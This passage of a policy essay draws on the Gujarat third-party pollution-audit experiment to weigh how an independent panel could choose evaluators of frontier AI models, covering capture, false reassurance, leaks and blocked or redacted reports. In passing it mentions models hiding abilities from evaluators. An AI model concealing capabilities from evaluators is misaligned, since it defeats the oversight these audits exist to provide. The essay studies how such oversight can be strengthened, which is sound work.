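- A lottery decided which auditor the plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
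- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reports with fresh measurements in both groups. Auditors reported that 7% of plants under the old system exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in boiler smoke, while the re-checks found that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it.

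| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants above the limit, according to re-checks | 44% | 39% |
| Share of those violations that auditors reported as legal | about 65% | about 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as legal was really a violation | about 34% | about 8% |

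The last two rows are calculated from the study's averages and assume that auditors never reported a legal reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, they missed more violations than the table shows. Even so, the gap between the systems is wider than the hypothetical gap between 60% and 30%. Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. So the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

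The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with almost all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an honest audit, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the assignments.

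### What the experiment can tell an AI panel

The experiment changed assignment, payment, checking and bonuses together, so the effect of the lottery alone is unknown. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them, and plants would go on looking for auditors with a reputation for leniency without the lottery.

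Some evidence hints at what each part of the system contributed, though it doesn't come from random assignment. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses began. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after a surprise re-check. Both findings suggest that checking the auditors' work produced much of the improvement.

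An admission panel would change who chooses the evaluators, but it wouldn't pay them or check their findings. The Gujarat reform did all three, so its 80% improvement is not a good estimate of what a panel alone would achieve.

A panel could have a second team re-check a random fifth of the studies by repeating them inside the enclave. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where two colleges measuring the same smoke should get similar numbers, because two good teams can disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability. If the panel paid a bonus for agreement, evaluators might simply report what they expected the second team to find. A better check would be to plant a fault occasionally and see who finds it, as in the proficiency tests that Kalkar and colleagues propose for applicants.

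### Capture and false reassurance

The industry could gain influence over a panel too. Members would talk constantly with developers' staff, and some might hope to work for those developers later. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors. A similar body could oversee a panel, but the industry could try to influence that body as well.

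Gujarat's lottery is a more promising answer, because lobbying can't influence a random draw. The panel would decide only whether each proposal was sound and safe, then draw lots if more passed than the machines could handle. A captured panel could still reject sound proposals, but it would have to do so openly and give reasons. Only a completely captured panel would be as partial as a developer choosing for itself.

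A panel can do more harm by giving credibility to studies that are too narrow. Suppose that half of all unsafe models have their faults in places the developer doesn't let anyone examine. The panel's evaluators miss 30% of the faults they are allowed to look for and all of the others, so they miss 65% overall. A clean report then lowers the reader's estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to only about 15%, which is no better than a report from the developer's evaluators in the first example. But a reader who trusts the panel and assumes the usual 30% miss rate will estimate 8%, about half the correct figure.

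This objection should worry supporters of panels most, because a panel could leave the public worse informed than it would be without one. The panel can reduce this risk by publishing, with every approval, a list of what the evaluators won't be able to examine, and by rejecting studies whose limits make their questions unanswerable. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests labelling audits with one of four assurance levels, depending partly on how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and neither of the two highest levels is feasible yet. Stating an audit's level would mislead fewer people than calling it "independent", though it would sound less impressive.

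### Few experts and slow decisions

AI evaluation is a small field, so a panel might choose the same people the developer would have, and its members might be former colleagues of the applicants. A panel could still help, because evaluators who no longer depend on the developer for their next invitation may report their findings more frankly, as the audit firms in Gujarat did when their clients couldn't drop them.

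Good terms may also attract more people. Gujarat's auditors volunteered for more audits under the new system than there were plants available, probably because the work paid well. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that having a public body appoint private auditors would draw on a wider range of skills, but warns that the extra bureaucracy could cause delays and limit the supply of auditors.

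Tech Policy Press suggests rotating assessors after they have worked with a single company for a set period, so that neither becomes dependent on the other. Frequent rotation would be wasteful with so few experts, since a new evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues say that financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, and suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit complicated work better.

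Panel review also takes time, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that every finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. If a panel takes four weeks to approve a study, the findings could therefore be out of date when they appear.

The panel could save time by approving some evaluators and tests in advance, but this would do little for outsiders with new questions about new models, the people a panel would help most. Developers will probably keep choosing evaluators themselves for urgent tests in the days before a release, so readers will still have reason to discount reports that find no problems.

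### Who pays for a leak

If an admitted researcher helped someone steal the weights, the developer could lose its most valuable asset, while the panel's members would at worst lose their seats. The panel may therefore take too many risks when admitting researchers. The developer may refuse too many studies, because a leak would hurt it directly, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a danger that a refused study would have uncovered.

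An enclave reduces the risk, and insurance could cover smaller losses but hardly the theft of a frontier model.

A panel might become too cautious. After a leak, everyone would know which members had approved the project, but nobody may ever find out that the panel refused a study that would have found a dangerous flaw. Members who care about their reputations could therefore learn to refuse anything unusual, which would protect the developer from scrutiny. Published approval rates and a right of appeal would make this easier to notice.

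### When the developer still controls the report

A developer that no longer controls admission can still limit what evaluators examine and publish. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* warns that private auditors may get less access than a public body would, because they lack its authority. Plants in Gujarat were less able to limit their auditors, who had a standard list of pollutants to measure and whose reports went to the regulator.

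A panel can at least make it costly for a developer to block a report. In the invented example, the panel's evaluators criticise 70% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose the developer blocks half of the critical reports. If nobody knows that the studies took place, the blocked reports leave no trace. But if the panel announces every study it admits and the date when the report is due, readers can draw conclusions from a missing report. It happens with 35% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, so the reader's estimate should rise to

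$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.35}{0.2 \times 0.35 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 64\%$$

This is exactly as high as after a published criticism, so the developer would gain nothing from readers who understood the arithmetic.

Studies also go unfinished for ordinary reasons, as some of the Yale projects did. If a fifth of all AI studies lapsed for reasons unrelated to their results, a missing report would raise the estimate only to about 33%. The panel could recover most of the lost information by asking each researcher to state publicly whether she chose to stop or the developer blocked her. The developer would have no right to edit that statement. Tech Policy Press also calls for a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

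Redaction is harder to counter, because a report is still published and may look complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let the public read a redacted version while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full one. A panel could compare the two and announce whether the missing evidence would change a reader's conclusion. But it would need a right to see the full version, which power over admission doesn't include.
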